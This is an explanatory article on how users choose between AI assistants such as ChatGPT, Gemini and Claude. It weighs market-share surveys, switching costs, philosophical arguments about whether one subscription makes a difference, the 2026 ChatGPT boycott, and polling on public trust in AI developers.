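# Choosing an AI Developer for Its Values: How Users Judge AI Companies and Whether It Affects What They Use

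## The market for AI assistants and its developers

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary written or spoken language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are among the best known. People usually choose between them based on things like the quality of the answers, the price, or which one came with their phone. Some also choose based on whether they approve of how the company behaves. Early in 2026, such preferences became public in a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. Strictly speaking, a choice is values-based only if the person would have chosen differently with a different opinion of the company's values. Such choices are hard to detect, partly because one app has far more users than any other and many people use two.

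### Companies, models and apps

A developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them to users. The model is the trained system that produces answers, and the app is the website or phone program people use to reach it. OpenAI's models are called GPT and its app is ChatGPT. Anthropic uses the name Claude for both, Google uses Gemini, and Elon Musk's company xAI uses Grok. Meta offers Meta AI, Microsoft offers Copilot, and two smaller companies, Perplexity in the United States and DeepSeek in China, name their assistants after themselves.

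Users do not always know which company makes which assistant. Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* put the developer's name beside ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in its questions, and identified Meta AI as the chatbot inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, presumably because some respondents would otherwise have had to guess. An app may also run on another company's model. Microsoft launched Copilot on OpenAI's models, so a person who switches from ChatGPT to Copilot because they dislike OpenAI may still be using an OpenAI model.

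Developers publish what they claim to value in several kinds of document. A mission statement gives the company's purpose in a sentence or two. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity, and xAI's is to understand the universe. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the company's models, such as develop weapons. A safety framework is longer and more technical, and describes the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the precautions it intends to take if a model has them. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta and xAI have published frameworks too. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic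 calls a constitution.

### Which assistants people use

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Jennifer Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026, all of whom had used at least one AI assistant in the past month. She recruited them through Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take part in studies. She asked which assistants they knew and had used, and which one they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, including looking things up, coding and companionship. A person's primary assistant is the one they use for the majority of their tasks.

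Members of an online panel differ from the public, so Zou gave more weight to answers from groups the panel had too few of. She weighted the sample to match the AI-using public rather than all adults. To estimate the make-up of that public, she combined census data on age and education with Pew Research Center polling on the rate of AI use in each group. Weighting to all adults instead would have lowered ChatGPT's share of primary users from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's from 25% to 31%.

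Zou works for Profound, which has a commercial interest in this market. Its software tracks how AI assistants describe and recommend brands, and helps brands influence what the assistants say about them, according to *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million* (Lazarus, 2026). Profound gains if marketers believe that several assistants matter and that each needs watching, and Zou does argue that the smaller assistants hold niches of their own. It is less clear what Profound would gain from ranking one developer above another.

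Her estimates for the eight assistants, in percent of AI users, have margins of error of at most 2.3 points:

| Assistant | Developer | Aware of it | Used it in the past month | Primary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 98.9 | 85.7 | 58.2 |
| Gemini | Google | 95.8 | 77.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude | Anthropic | 79.4 | 34.1 | 7.0 |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 78.7 | 35.0 | 4.1 |
| Meta AI | Meta | 77.4 | 20.5 | 0.6 |
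| Grok | xAI | 68.5 | 19.9 | 1.8 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | 46.8 | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 44.5 | 9.7 | 0.6 |

Most users have heard of several alternatives to the assistant they rely on. The big drop is between using an assistant and depending on it. The share of users who name ChatGPT as their primary assistant is about two thirds of the share who used it in the past month. The ratio is a third for Gemini and about a fifth for Claude.

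Polls of all adults show much lower use of the smaller assistants. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 Americans in early March, using a panel recruited by sampling home addresses, and found that 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week, 21% Gemini and 3% Claude. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), based on a survey two weeks earlier, reports that 44% of adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude. These polls found one Claude user for every seven to ten ChatGPT users, compared with four for every ten in Zou's sample. Claude's growth during the spring accounts for some of the difference. But Epoch AI still put its past-week use at only 4.3% of adults in early April, and enthusiasm for new software is probably more common among people who answer online surveys for pay. Weighting by age and education cannot correct for that.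 All three polls rank ChatGPT first and Gemini second, but they don't all rank Claude third, as Pew found Copilot, Meta AI and Grok ahead of it in February.

Much of the pattern has explanations unrelated to anyone's values. Claude is the primary assistant for 33% of coding tasks in Zou's data, close to ChatGPT's 39%, though it has only 7% of users overall. Other people never chose their assistant. Only 28% of Copilot users with a paid plan pay for it themselves, and the rest get it from an employer or a school. Google builds Gemini into Android and its office software, so it reaches people who never went looking for a chatbot, as the marketing executive Michael King said in Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026).

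### Market share after June 2026

Analytics firms have published newer figures than Zou's, but these vary widely. In November the marketing agency Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 81.4% of worldwide sessions across six assistants from July to September, with Claude at 6.8% and Gemini at 5%, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). But the analytics firm Apptopia put ChatGPT at 30.7% of daily users of AI apps in September and Claude at 14.9%, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. Two slightly earlier sets of figures fall in between, one from the measurement firm Comscore's panel data, which Digiday covered, and the other from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, reported in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*.

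| Measured by | Period in 2026 | Unit | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | May | Monthly users | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Comscore | June | Prompts from an opt-in panel | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Zou | June | Primary assistant of US users | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% |
| Graphite | July to September | Website and mobile-app sessions | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |

The estimates differ partly because some count users and others count sessions. A person who opens ChatGPT sixty times a month and Gemini twice counts as one user of each, but adds sixty sessions to ChatGPT's total and two to Gemini's. Phones seem to explain more of the spread. Graphite and Big Technology both used data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, but Big Technology counted only website visits and put ChatGPT at 57% in August. Mobile devices accounted for 89% of the sessions in Graphite's estimate,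 according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, and Graphite left out desktop apps for lack of reliable data. That omission probably lowers Claude's share in the estimate, because many of its users write code. Like Profound, Graphite sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers.

ChatGPT leads on all of these measures. Second place depends on the measure, and a writer could cite accurate figures to present Claude as either a major product or a niche one.

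A falling market share is poor evidence that users are leaving. Sensor Tower's count of ChatGPT's monthly users rose from 1.05 billion in December 2025 to 1.11 billion in May 2026, while ChatGPT's share fell from 52.8% to 46.4% because its rivals grew faster. Researchers at three universities found a similar pattern in app data from May 2023 to December 2025. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that each major model launch in their data coincided with growth in the whole market, with little sign that one assistant gained at another's expense. A claim that users abandoned a developer over its conduct therefore needs evidence that users left, not just that a rival grew.

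### Using several assistants, and leaving one

Economists call it multihoming when people use two or more competing products at the same time. This is easy with AI assistants, since most have a free version. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. Dividing tasks this way was most common among people who mainly used Claude (51%) and least common among those who mainly used Gemini (38%).

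Apptopia finds much less use of multiple assistants than Zou does. Big Technology reports from Apptopia's data that more than 80% of users actively use a single chatbot and about 10% use two. The share using at least two apps had been rising, from 5% at the end of 2023 to 20% at the end of 2025, according to Apptopia figures in *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Apptopia and Zou measure different things. Apptopia tracks mobile apps, so a person with ChatGPT on the phone and Claude on an office computer could count as a user of one assistant. Zou asked people directly and would have counted both.

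Multihoming lets users who disapprove of a developer use its assistant less without quitting it. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month, according to Apptopia data reported in Big Technology. That average could reflect a few people quitting or many cutting back slightly, and it doesn't show why they did so. Either way, a count of deleted accounts would miss most of the shift in use.

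The switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, habit or stored context by changing assistant. Money is the smallest part for most people, since about a third of ChatGPT's users in Zou's survey were on a paid plan, and under a fifth of Gemini's. Stored context can matter more, because conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files build up with use, and a new assistant starts without them. Respondents also used a five-point scale to rate their reasons for staying. Gemini's primary users rated switching cost lower than any other group did, at 2.9, which is still near the middle of the scale. Claude's primary users gave habit the lowest rating of any group, at 3.3.

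Continued use is therefore weak evidence of approval. A person may think badly of a developer but stay because they don't want to lose two years of saved conversations. New users have no such history to lose, and there have been many of them. Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between. New users may soon find it harder to switch, because daily use builds up habits and stored context, and people are using AI more often. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

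### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what people say they prefer or would choose, in a survey or a hypothetical choice. Researchers can use stated preferences to isolate a single reason for choosing an assistant, by describing two that differ only in who made them, but respondents give up nothing by answering.

A revealed preference is a choice people show through what they download, pay for and use. It reflects real trade-offs, including the effort of switching, but not the reason for the choice. Someone could download Claude because they admire Anthropic, because they need it for a coding job or because a colleague recommended it.

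Zou's survey measures stated preferences with simple trust rankings and a more elaborate choice experiment on privacy features. Her usage figures are closer to revealed preference, but they rely on people's memory of what they did. The analytics firms record or estimate behaviour without relying on memory, but they do not ask people the reasons for it.

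## Reasons to choose a developer for its values

Only some of the people who cancel a subscription do so because of the company's values. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether values are a good reason for such choices, mostly using examples like factory-farmed chicken and fair-trade coffee, and most of what they worked out also applies to AI subscriptions.

### When a choice counts as values-based

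A choice between AI developers is values-based if it depended on the person's opinion of the developers' values. One workable test is to imagine that the person thought equally well of both developers, with the products and prices unchanged. The choice was values-based if the person would then have picked the other product or would have had no reason to prefer either. A test that allowed any change of opinion would be too broad, because almost anyone would stop using an assistant if they learned that its developer had people killed.

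Suppose a user finds assistant A worth $5 a month more than assistant B, but disapproves of A's developer. If avoiding that company is worth $8 a month to them, they choose B, and the choice is values-based. If avoiding it is worth only $3, they choose A. They would still express disapproval in a survey, but it doesn't change what they buy.

The belief does not have to be true. Someone who leaves a company over a false rumour has still made a values-based choice.

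Liking how a model behaves and trusting a company's competence are both different from choosing a developer for its values. A person who prefers an assistant because it is polite or rarely refuses requests would still prefer it if another company bought the model and left it unchanged. Someone may expect Google to keep their data safe because it employs good security engineers, and would do so even if they thought its executives cared only about profit.

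Other people stop using a company's products because their friends did, or because politicians they support condemned the company. They may have no opinion of the company themselves. If someone would go back because their friends changed their minds, even though their own view of the company hadn't changed, they were following their friends. In practice the motives mix, since people get many of their opinions about companies from friends and politicians.

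The definition is easiest to apply when two companies offer the same model, as OpenAI and Microsoft roughly did when Copilot launched. If their prices and apps are also equally good, a user who picks the company they think better of has made a values-based choice.

Choosing by values is harder when a company the user disapproves of has the better model. However strongly they disapprove, they make a values-based choice only by settling for a weaker model instead. Some users will keep the better model for difficult work and use the weaker one for everything else, so each task is a separate choice and only some of those choices are values-based.

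A user who dislikes an assistant's restrictions is usually reacting to the product. Suppose a user switches assistants because the first one won't write a violent scene. They would have stayed if the developer had relaxed the restriction, whatever they thought of the company. But some people take a refusal as a sign that the company is paternalistic, and would leave even if it removed the restriction. They are choosing based on values even though they reject the more cautious developer, because the definition doesn't favour any particular values.

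An employee whose employer picks the tool hasn't chosen the product, so using it doesn't show whether the employee would choose a developer for its values. The employer may have chosen it for that reason, and the employee may choose differently at home. This affects how to interpret usage figures, since most people on a paid Copilot plan in Zou's survey got it from an employer or a school.

Real decisions are often less clear than these. In *Cancelling GPT subscription*, an online discussion from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, people considered giving up ChatGPT because they thought paying for it did harm. One paid $20 a month each to OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought they would lose little by switching to OpenAI's free version. Another already found Claude often better than GPT-4 for help with writing. If this person cancelled ChatGPT, even they might not know whether they would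 have kept it if they had thought better of OpenAI.

### What values predict about a company's treatment of its users

Even a purely selfish user can have a reason to care about a developer's values. People tell assistants about their health, work and relationships, and cannot see what the company does with the conversations. They also can't know what it will do in two years, when a long saved history makes it harder to leave. Contracts and privacy law determine part of this, and the company's managers decide the rest. If the managers' values influence those decisions, a user who knows roughly what those values are can partly predict how the company will treat them.

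A company's values in public matters are weak evidence of how it will treat its customers. A company could refuse to build weapons and still raise its prices or keep chat logs for years. Executives' stated intentions may also become unreliable when the company needs money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising "a last resort", but OpenAI has since started running ads. The historian Rutger Bregman points this out in *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, a 2026 Irish Examiner reprint of his Guardian column. Altman's remark was not a promise, but a user who relied on it to predict that OpenAI would avoid ads would have been disappointed.

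A defender of the argument can reply that weak evidence is still worth using when there is nothing better, and that some evidence is more relevant than the rest. For example, a company's record with personal data is a better guide to privacy than its position on autonomous weapons. By the same reasoning, a company's values become less useful as a guide when direct evidence improves, such as when the company publishes how long it keeps conversations and an independent auditor confirms it.

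### Whether one subscription makes a difference

Other users care less about how a developer treats them than about what their money pays for. They argue that subscriptions fund more of what the developer already does, and that some of this is harmful, or worse than what a rival would do with the same money. They conclude that they have a reason to pay the rival.

The usual reply is that a company with a billion users won't change its behaviour if it loses one. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection. It is most troubling for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because they want to condemn what the customers do together but seem unable to criticise any one customer.

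Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives a well-known answer to the objection that one purchase makes no difference. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of setting off an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered. Kagan doesn't know the real number but argues that it doesn't matter, because if the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, a 1 in T chance of setting off an order for T chickens still gives an expected effect of one chicken.

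He then corrects a simplification by explaining that the total number of buyers that day matters, not a shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them makes a difference, including the person who bought the fiftieth, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. If exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by not buying. A shopper with no idea of the day's total should treat every remainder after division by 25 as equally likely, so the chance of making a difference is again 1 in 25. Kagan grants that a shopper who somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy can buy a chicken without affecting any animal.

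The same calculation applies to a $20 subscription. Suppose a developer cuts its monthly spending by $1 million for every 50,000 subscribers who cancel. One cancellation has a 1 in 50,000 chance of triggering a $1 million cut, so its expected effect is a cut of $20 a month. If the developer reacts only to every 500,000 cancellations, and then cuts $10 million, the expected cut is still $20.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Mark Budolfson (2018) argues that this reasoning is invalid because people usually know something about how far away the threshold is. He gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Kagan's method would suggest that buying one shirt leads Richard to print about one more. But anyone familiar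 with his sales history knows there is almost no chance that he will sell exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

Richard's surplus is unusually large, but Budolfson thinks real supply chains have smaller ones at every stage, such as supermarket meat that passes its date and ends up as dog food. The reliability of these buffers matters more than their size. He compares the situation to an election in which one candidate has a dependable lead, so the chance of casting the deciding vote is far smaller than one divided by the number of voters.

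In a second version of the subscription example, also with invented figures, the developer has a single threshold. It will cut its monthly spending by $20 million if at least a million subscribers leave, and will do nothing if fewer do. A subscriber has seen a forecast of how many others will cancel. The forecast's errors follow a bell curve, and the true number has about a two-in-three chance of falling within 100,000 of the forecast. The subscriber's own cancellation affects the developer's spending only if exactly 999,999 others cancel.

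| Forecast of other cancellations | Chance that one more reaches the threshold | Expected cut in monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 | $80 |
| 900,000 | 1 in 410,000 | $48 |
| 800,000 | 1 in 1.9 million | $11 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 23 million | $0.89 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 750 million | $0.03 |

The subscription price, the threshold and the size of the cut are the same in every row. Only the distance between the forecast and the threshold changes, and the result ranges from four times the subscription price down to three cents. The subscriber would get Kagan's answer of $20 only by treating every number of cancellations from zero to 999,999 as equally likely. His result therefore depends on the customer knowing nothing about how close the threshold is. When customers do know something, the expected effect can be far smaller than the average effect, or larger if the forecast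 is near the threshold.

Which row describes a real developer depends on the decision. A budget can change in many small steps as revenue comes in above or below plan, and an outsider rarely knows how close the next step is, so Kagan's estimate seems reasonable there. A decision to give up a military contract is more like Richard's print run. The company either gives it up or doesn't, and its managers would probably need to see a very large loss of customers first. The same cancellation could therefore have an expected effect of about $20 on the developer's spending and almost none on the policy the customer objects to. Budolfson argues similarly, in the abstract of a talk about newer replies to his objection, that even if these replies show that voting or consumer choice is often effective in particular circumstances, they also show that it could be almost useless in others.

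In *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription*, Michael Dickens (2025) tries to estimate the effect on spending without a threshold. He assumes that an extra dollar of revenue raises an AI company's valuation by about $7, and that the company raises new capital worth 5% to 20% of its valuation. A $20 payment would then lead to between $7 and $28 of additional spending, which is in the same range as Kagan's answer. The inputs are guesses, and Dickens found no useful evidence on how a startup's funding depends on its revenue. Sceptics reply that the leading developers are not short of money. They argue that a developer that needed another billion dollars could raise it by selling shares, and that a single subscription would only slightly change the share price.

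Dickens estimated how much a subscriber should donate to AI safety charities to make up for the harm. His average estimate was $0.87 per dollar of subscription, but his median was only $0.06, because the average depends on a small chance that the harm is very large. His argument gives only limited support to choosing between developers, because he thinks that money for any of the leading companies speeds up dangerous AI. He considers whether Anthropic is an exception, but suspects it is not. He pays for Claude himself, and decided to donate a dollar for every dollar he spends on it.

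A tiny expected effect might still give a user some reason to choose one developer over another. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a philosophy blog post, discusses the philosopher Julia Nefsky's doubts about expected-value arguments in general. Nefsky observes that they rely on either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very small difference. Cancelling a subscription can involve either, since it has a minute chance of ending a contract and may take $20 from a budget of billions.

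Kagan argues that if many small acts together cause a noticeable harm, at least one of them must make a noticeable difference. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to notice, so that no single flip seems to hurt him although together they cause agony. Kagan says this is impossible. If the victim says he feels no pain with every switch off, and can never tell one setting from the next, he would have to give the same answer at every setting, including the last. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and each person has some chance of flipping it. If Kagan is right, a series of payments can't turn a developer's conduct from good to bad unless at least one of them matters. But this doesn't answer Budolfson's objection, because a customer may know that their own payment is nowhere near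 the one that matters.

Richard Chappell offers a different defence in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He argues that the best reasons for thinking one person's action futile are usually reasons for thinking the group's action futile too. If so, what each person should do doesn't conflict with what they should all do. He tests this against Budolfson's buffers by asking how many more people would have to change their behaviour to overcome them.

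In the bottom row of the table, 100,000 extra cancellations would raise the chance of a spending cut from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 740. A campaign of that size would be nearly as futile as one person's cancellation, as Chappell expects. But 400,000 extra cancellations would raise the chance to about one half, an expected cut of $25 per participant, compared with three cents for one of them acting alone. The conflict therefore arises only for groups large enough to reach the threshold.

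### Complicity

Some people don't want to pay a developer they think does wrong, even if the payment changes nothing. They believe that customers take part in wrongdoing by funding it, and that it is wrong to take part willingly. Budolfson notes that the philosopher Tom Regan argued this way about meat. Regan held that it is wrong to buy the meat industry's products because the industry violates the rights of animals.

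Budolfson thinks inefficacy threatens this argument too. If one purchase has no effect on a farm's revenue, the shopper has not benefited the farm, and it's hard to say what they contributed. His point is less convincing for a subscription. Supermarkets and wholesalers stand between a shopper and a farm, and their waste can absorb a single purchase. A subscriber pays the developer, so canceling reduces the developer's revenue by $20, minus any commission. It's uncertain whether the company will then behave differently, but someone can help fund a project that would have gone ahead anyway.

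Kagan rejects dividing responsibility for a group's results into equal shares, which would make each of a million subscribers answer for a millionth of what the company does with their money. He uses a case from Derek Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. Equal shares would credit the fifth person with five lives, even though the other four would have saved all 25 without them. That credit could justify joining the group even when the fifth person might have saved someone else, who then died.

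The talk abstract *Ethical Consumption* defends a duty that doesn't depend on each person's share or individual effect, only on whether people can make a real difference together. Kagan doubts that a group duty settles what one member should do. If a million subscribers ought to leave but the rest are plainly going to stay, it isn't obvious that the one still deciding has a duty to leave.

Complicity also has no clear limit. A pacifist who leaves ChatGPT because of OpenAI's Pentagon contract gains little by moving to Claude, because Anthropic has also agreed to some military uses, including missile defence. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so someone who objects only to those uses has a reason to distinguish between the two companies. Applying the argument strictly may mean giving up AI assistants altogether, so most people who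 accept it must decide which wrongs are serious enough to rule out a developer.

### Whether consumers should enforce their values through the market

When a group of customers acts on its values to change a company's behaviour, it exercises power over other people, not all of whom share those values. *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice*, a Stanford CDDRL talk abstract, asks whether, if consumers may press companies to treat animals better, they may also press pharmacies to stop selling the morning-after pill, or Wal-Mart to drop books and music they find offensive.

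The philosopher Waheed Hussain answered in 2012 that consumers may apply such pressure only under democratic conditions. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote his six conditions. The pressure must not deprive anyone of basic liberties and must serve a reasonable conception of the common good. The formal democratic process must not have dealt with the issue already. The campaign's decisions must be suitably representative and deliberative, and must produce standards that could become law. The campaign must also try to raise awareness and, if necessary, put the issue before legislators.

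Hussain limits these conditions to people who shop to change how others behave. They do not apply to people who only want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing, or who are expressing an opinion. They also do not apply to people who choose on price and quality, because markets need such choices to produce gains for everyone.

The ChatGPT boycott meets some of the conditions more easily than others. Nobody has a basic liberty to receive subscription income, the organisers can describe limits on surveillance as a common good, and legislators in many places are still considering AI regulation. But one complaint was that immigration officials had used a screening tool powered by ChatGPT, and those officials worked for an elected government. Another was that OpenAI's president had donated $25 million to a political committee supporting Donald Trump. Punishing a company for an executive's donation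 comes close to punishing political participation, though customers have political freedom too. Bregman also urges Europeans to join in order to influence American politics, which makes it hard to call the campaign representative of the citizens it affects. A campaign against Anthropic for refusing military work would have to meet the same conditions.

Fink and Schubert make three objections to Hussain. First, a consumer who violates his conditions could escape them by becoming entirely selfish and caring only about price and quality, which hardly seems like moral progress. Second, ordinary shopping also transforms society, as Hussain accepts, so by his reasoning it should be both subject to the conditions and exempt from them. Third, an individual purchase made to change a company often changes nothing, and then the consumer exercises no power for democratic rules to restrain.

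That last objection is the inefficacy problem again, but here it favours the customer, because the less effect one cancellation has, the less the person needs anyone's permission for it. Organisers who can move hundreds of thousands of customers do have power over a company, and Hussain's conditions seem to suit them better than their followers. Other philosophers accept market pressure more readily. In *Ethical Consumerism*, MacDonald and Barry (2018) defend what they call market vigilantism and list it with activism, volunteering and donations as a way people try to improve the world.

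### The dispute over Bregman's case for a boycott

Bregman argues for quitting ChatGPT mainly on the grounds that a boycott could work. He claims that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, targeted the city's buses in 1955 and left the rest of segregation alone. The Nestlé boycott of 1977 and the Bud Light boycott of 2023 also had one clear target and plenty of alternative products. He argues that campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed because leaving was too hard. He says that cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds, that the alternatives are as good or better, and that OpenAI is losing money.

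An earlier version of Bregman's case, posted on LinkedIn, set off a debate among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. One participant objected that Bregman claimed a consistent historical pattern but gave only one example, the Montgomery boycott, and did not show that it did much to end segregation. Another replied that activists widely agree on the value of choosing a specific target at the right time. The critic answered that activists have incentives to believe this whether or not it is true. The critic still did not want to discourage anyone from leaving ChatGPT, and thought reducing OpenAI's revenue would be good for the world.

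The column's other examples don't fix the problems with its historical argument. The Montgomery bus boycott was narrow but not easy, since residents had to find other ways to get to work for 381 days. Its effect is also hard to isolate, because the Supreme Court ruled against bus segregation there in 1956. The Bud Light campaign illustrates Hussain's worry, because it began among conservatives angry that the brand had worked with a transgender influencer. A few successes also cannot establish a pattern without a count of the narrow, easy boycotts that failed.

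Bregman's evidence that OpenAI is vulnerable is mixed as well. He cites a fall in its market share from 69% to 45% in a year, but a company can lose share while gaining users, as ChatGPT did in the first half of 2026. Heavy financial losses might make OpenAI more sensitive to cancellations, but they might also mean it depends more on investors than on subscribers. Bregman replies that investors watch subscriber numbers closely.

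The person who began the debate suggested that even a 5% chance of harming OpenAI, or of pushing it to reform, might justify putting effort and money into the campaign. That reasoning makes sense for an organiser or donor, whose contribution could decide whether the campaign happens at all. Someone deciding whether to cancel needs to know instead how much their own cancellation would add to that chance, which depends on how close the campaign is to a threshold.

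It is unclear whether free users hurt OpenAI overall when they leave ChatGPT. As one participant pointed out, the company saves the cost of answering them but may lose some of its investors' confidence. Bregman tells free users to delete the app anyway, arguing that their conversations still feed the company's systems.

A cancellation may matter most for its effect on other people. Holly Lawford-Smith argues in *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal* (2015) that buying only ethically produced goods can be a first step towards collective action, because it shows others that a person is committed. The signal is reliable because it requires some sacrifice. By that standard, the switch Bregman advises shows little commitment, since it takes ten seconds and the new assistant is equally good. He also asks people who quit to tell at least one other person why, which takes more effort and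 could reach customers whom a silent cancellation would not.

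## How people form a view of a developer's values

People can only judge a developer they have heard of, and their judgement only affects their choice of assistant if they know which assistant the company makes. Many Americans have no opinion of any developer except the largest. Those who do have an opinion base it on the news, what they already think of the company's owner, and their experience with the product.

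### Hearing of the company

Alvarez, Clark and Halsey asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies on a list they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026). Of these voters, 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic, 42% of DeepSeek and 15% of xAI. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, an invented company on the list, so few people were ticking names at random.

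Awareness of the newer companies varied by party and education. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic and 10 points more likely to have heard of OpenAI. The gaps between people with a postgraduate degree and those with no more than a high school education were 26 points for Anthropic and 20 for OpenAI. The survey had no question about where people had heard of the companies. It began two weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, so news coverage may have raised Anthropic's figure, but a single survey can't show whether awareness rose.

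Some products are much better known than their makers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of adults had heard of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", more than three times the share of voters who recognised xAI by name. In the same survey, 90% had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Claude, which makes Claude about as well known as Anthropic.

None of these surveys asked people to match companies with products, and Verasight printed the maker's name beside most of the assistants. The surveys therefore don't measure how many ChatGPT users know that OpenAI makes it. Someone who doesn't know could disapprove of OpenAI and keep using ChatGPT without noticing a conflict.

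### Having an opinion at all

The polling firm Morning Consult regularly asks Americans whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026. In the table below, "trust" combines the answers "a lot" and "some", and "distrust" combines "not much" and "not at all". The last column leaves out people with no opinion and is approximate because it uses rounded figures.

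| Brand | No opinion (%) | Trust (%) | Distrust (%) | Trust among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 47 | 38 | 15 | 72 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 47 | 37 | 16 | 70 |
| Anthropic | 73 | 17 | 9 | 65 |
| Perplexity | 68 | 20 | 12 | 63 |
| OpenAI | 44 | 32 | 23 | 58 |
| Meta AI | 32 | 38 | 30 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 16 | 16 | 50 |

Nearly three quarters of adults had no opinion of Anthropic, and 80% had none of xAI. People who don't use AI were about 20 percentage points more likely than average to have no opinion of a given brand.

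Well-known and little-known companies are hard to compare because many people have no opinion of the little-known ones. Pollsters often report net trust, the share who trust a company minus the share who distrust it. People with no opinion count as zero, so an obscure company can't score very high or very low. OpenAI (+9) and Anthropic (+8) were almost level on net trust, but among people with an opinion, Anthropic was ahead by about seven points.

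The same thing happens in YouGov's (2026) brand tracking for February to July. Claude's net score for accuracy was 14.4 among all users of generative AI and 24.3 among those who had heard of Claude. Only 59.3% had heard of it, and dividing 14.4 by 0.593 gives 24.3, so the whole difference comes from removing people who couldn't have had a view.

People also struggle to describe how AI companies differ. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April. Most had little to say about particular companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Values seemed to matter to those who did have opinions, who talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether a company put profit before the public good.

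Companies' reputations for safety are even weaker. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,566 registered voters by the polling firm co/efficient. When asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came first among the companies, with 10%. On the more familiar subject of online search, 54% of the same voters named Google.

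### What people base their opinions on

Public disputes can show what a company will refuse to do, but many people don't follow them. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, on 25 February 2026, at the height of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 12% had heard a lot about the dispute and 56% had heard little or nothing. A month later, Slingshot Strategies asked more than a thousand people whether they had strong feelings about any AI companies, without mentioning the dispute. Several praised Anthropic's position on military use and surveillance, which is direct evidence that the dispute affected some opinions, though only a small number of respondents said this.

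Approval of a developer on one issue may not carry over to another. Someone could admire Anthropic's refusal to assist with surveillance and still not want it to judge its own products. In June, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. 14% chose Anthropic, 30% chose the government, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation.

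Opinions of a company's leader matter most when the leader is famous. Slingshot Strategies asked what people thought of Elon Musk owning Grok, and found that their answers reflected their existing feelings about Musk more than the product. Because the question mentioned Musk, the answers probably exaggerate how often people think of him when choosing an assistant.

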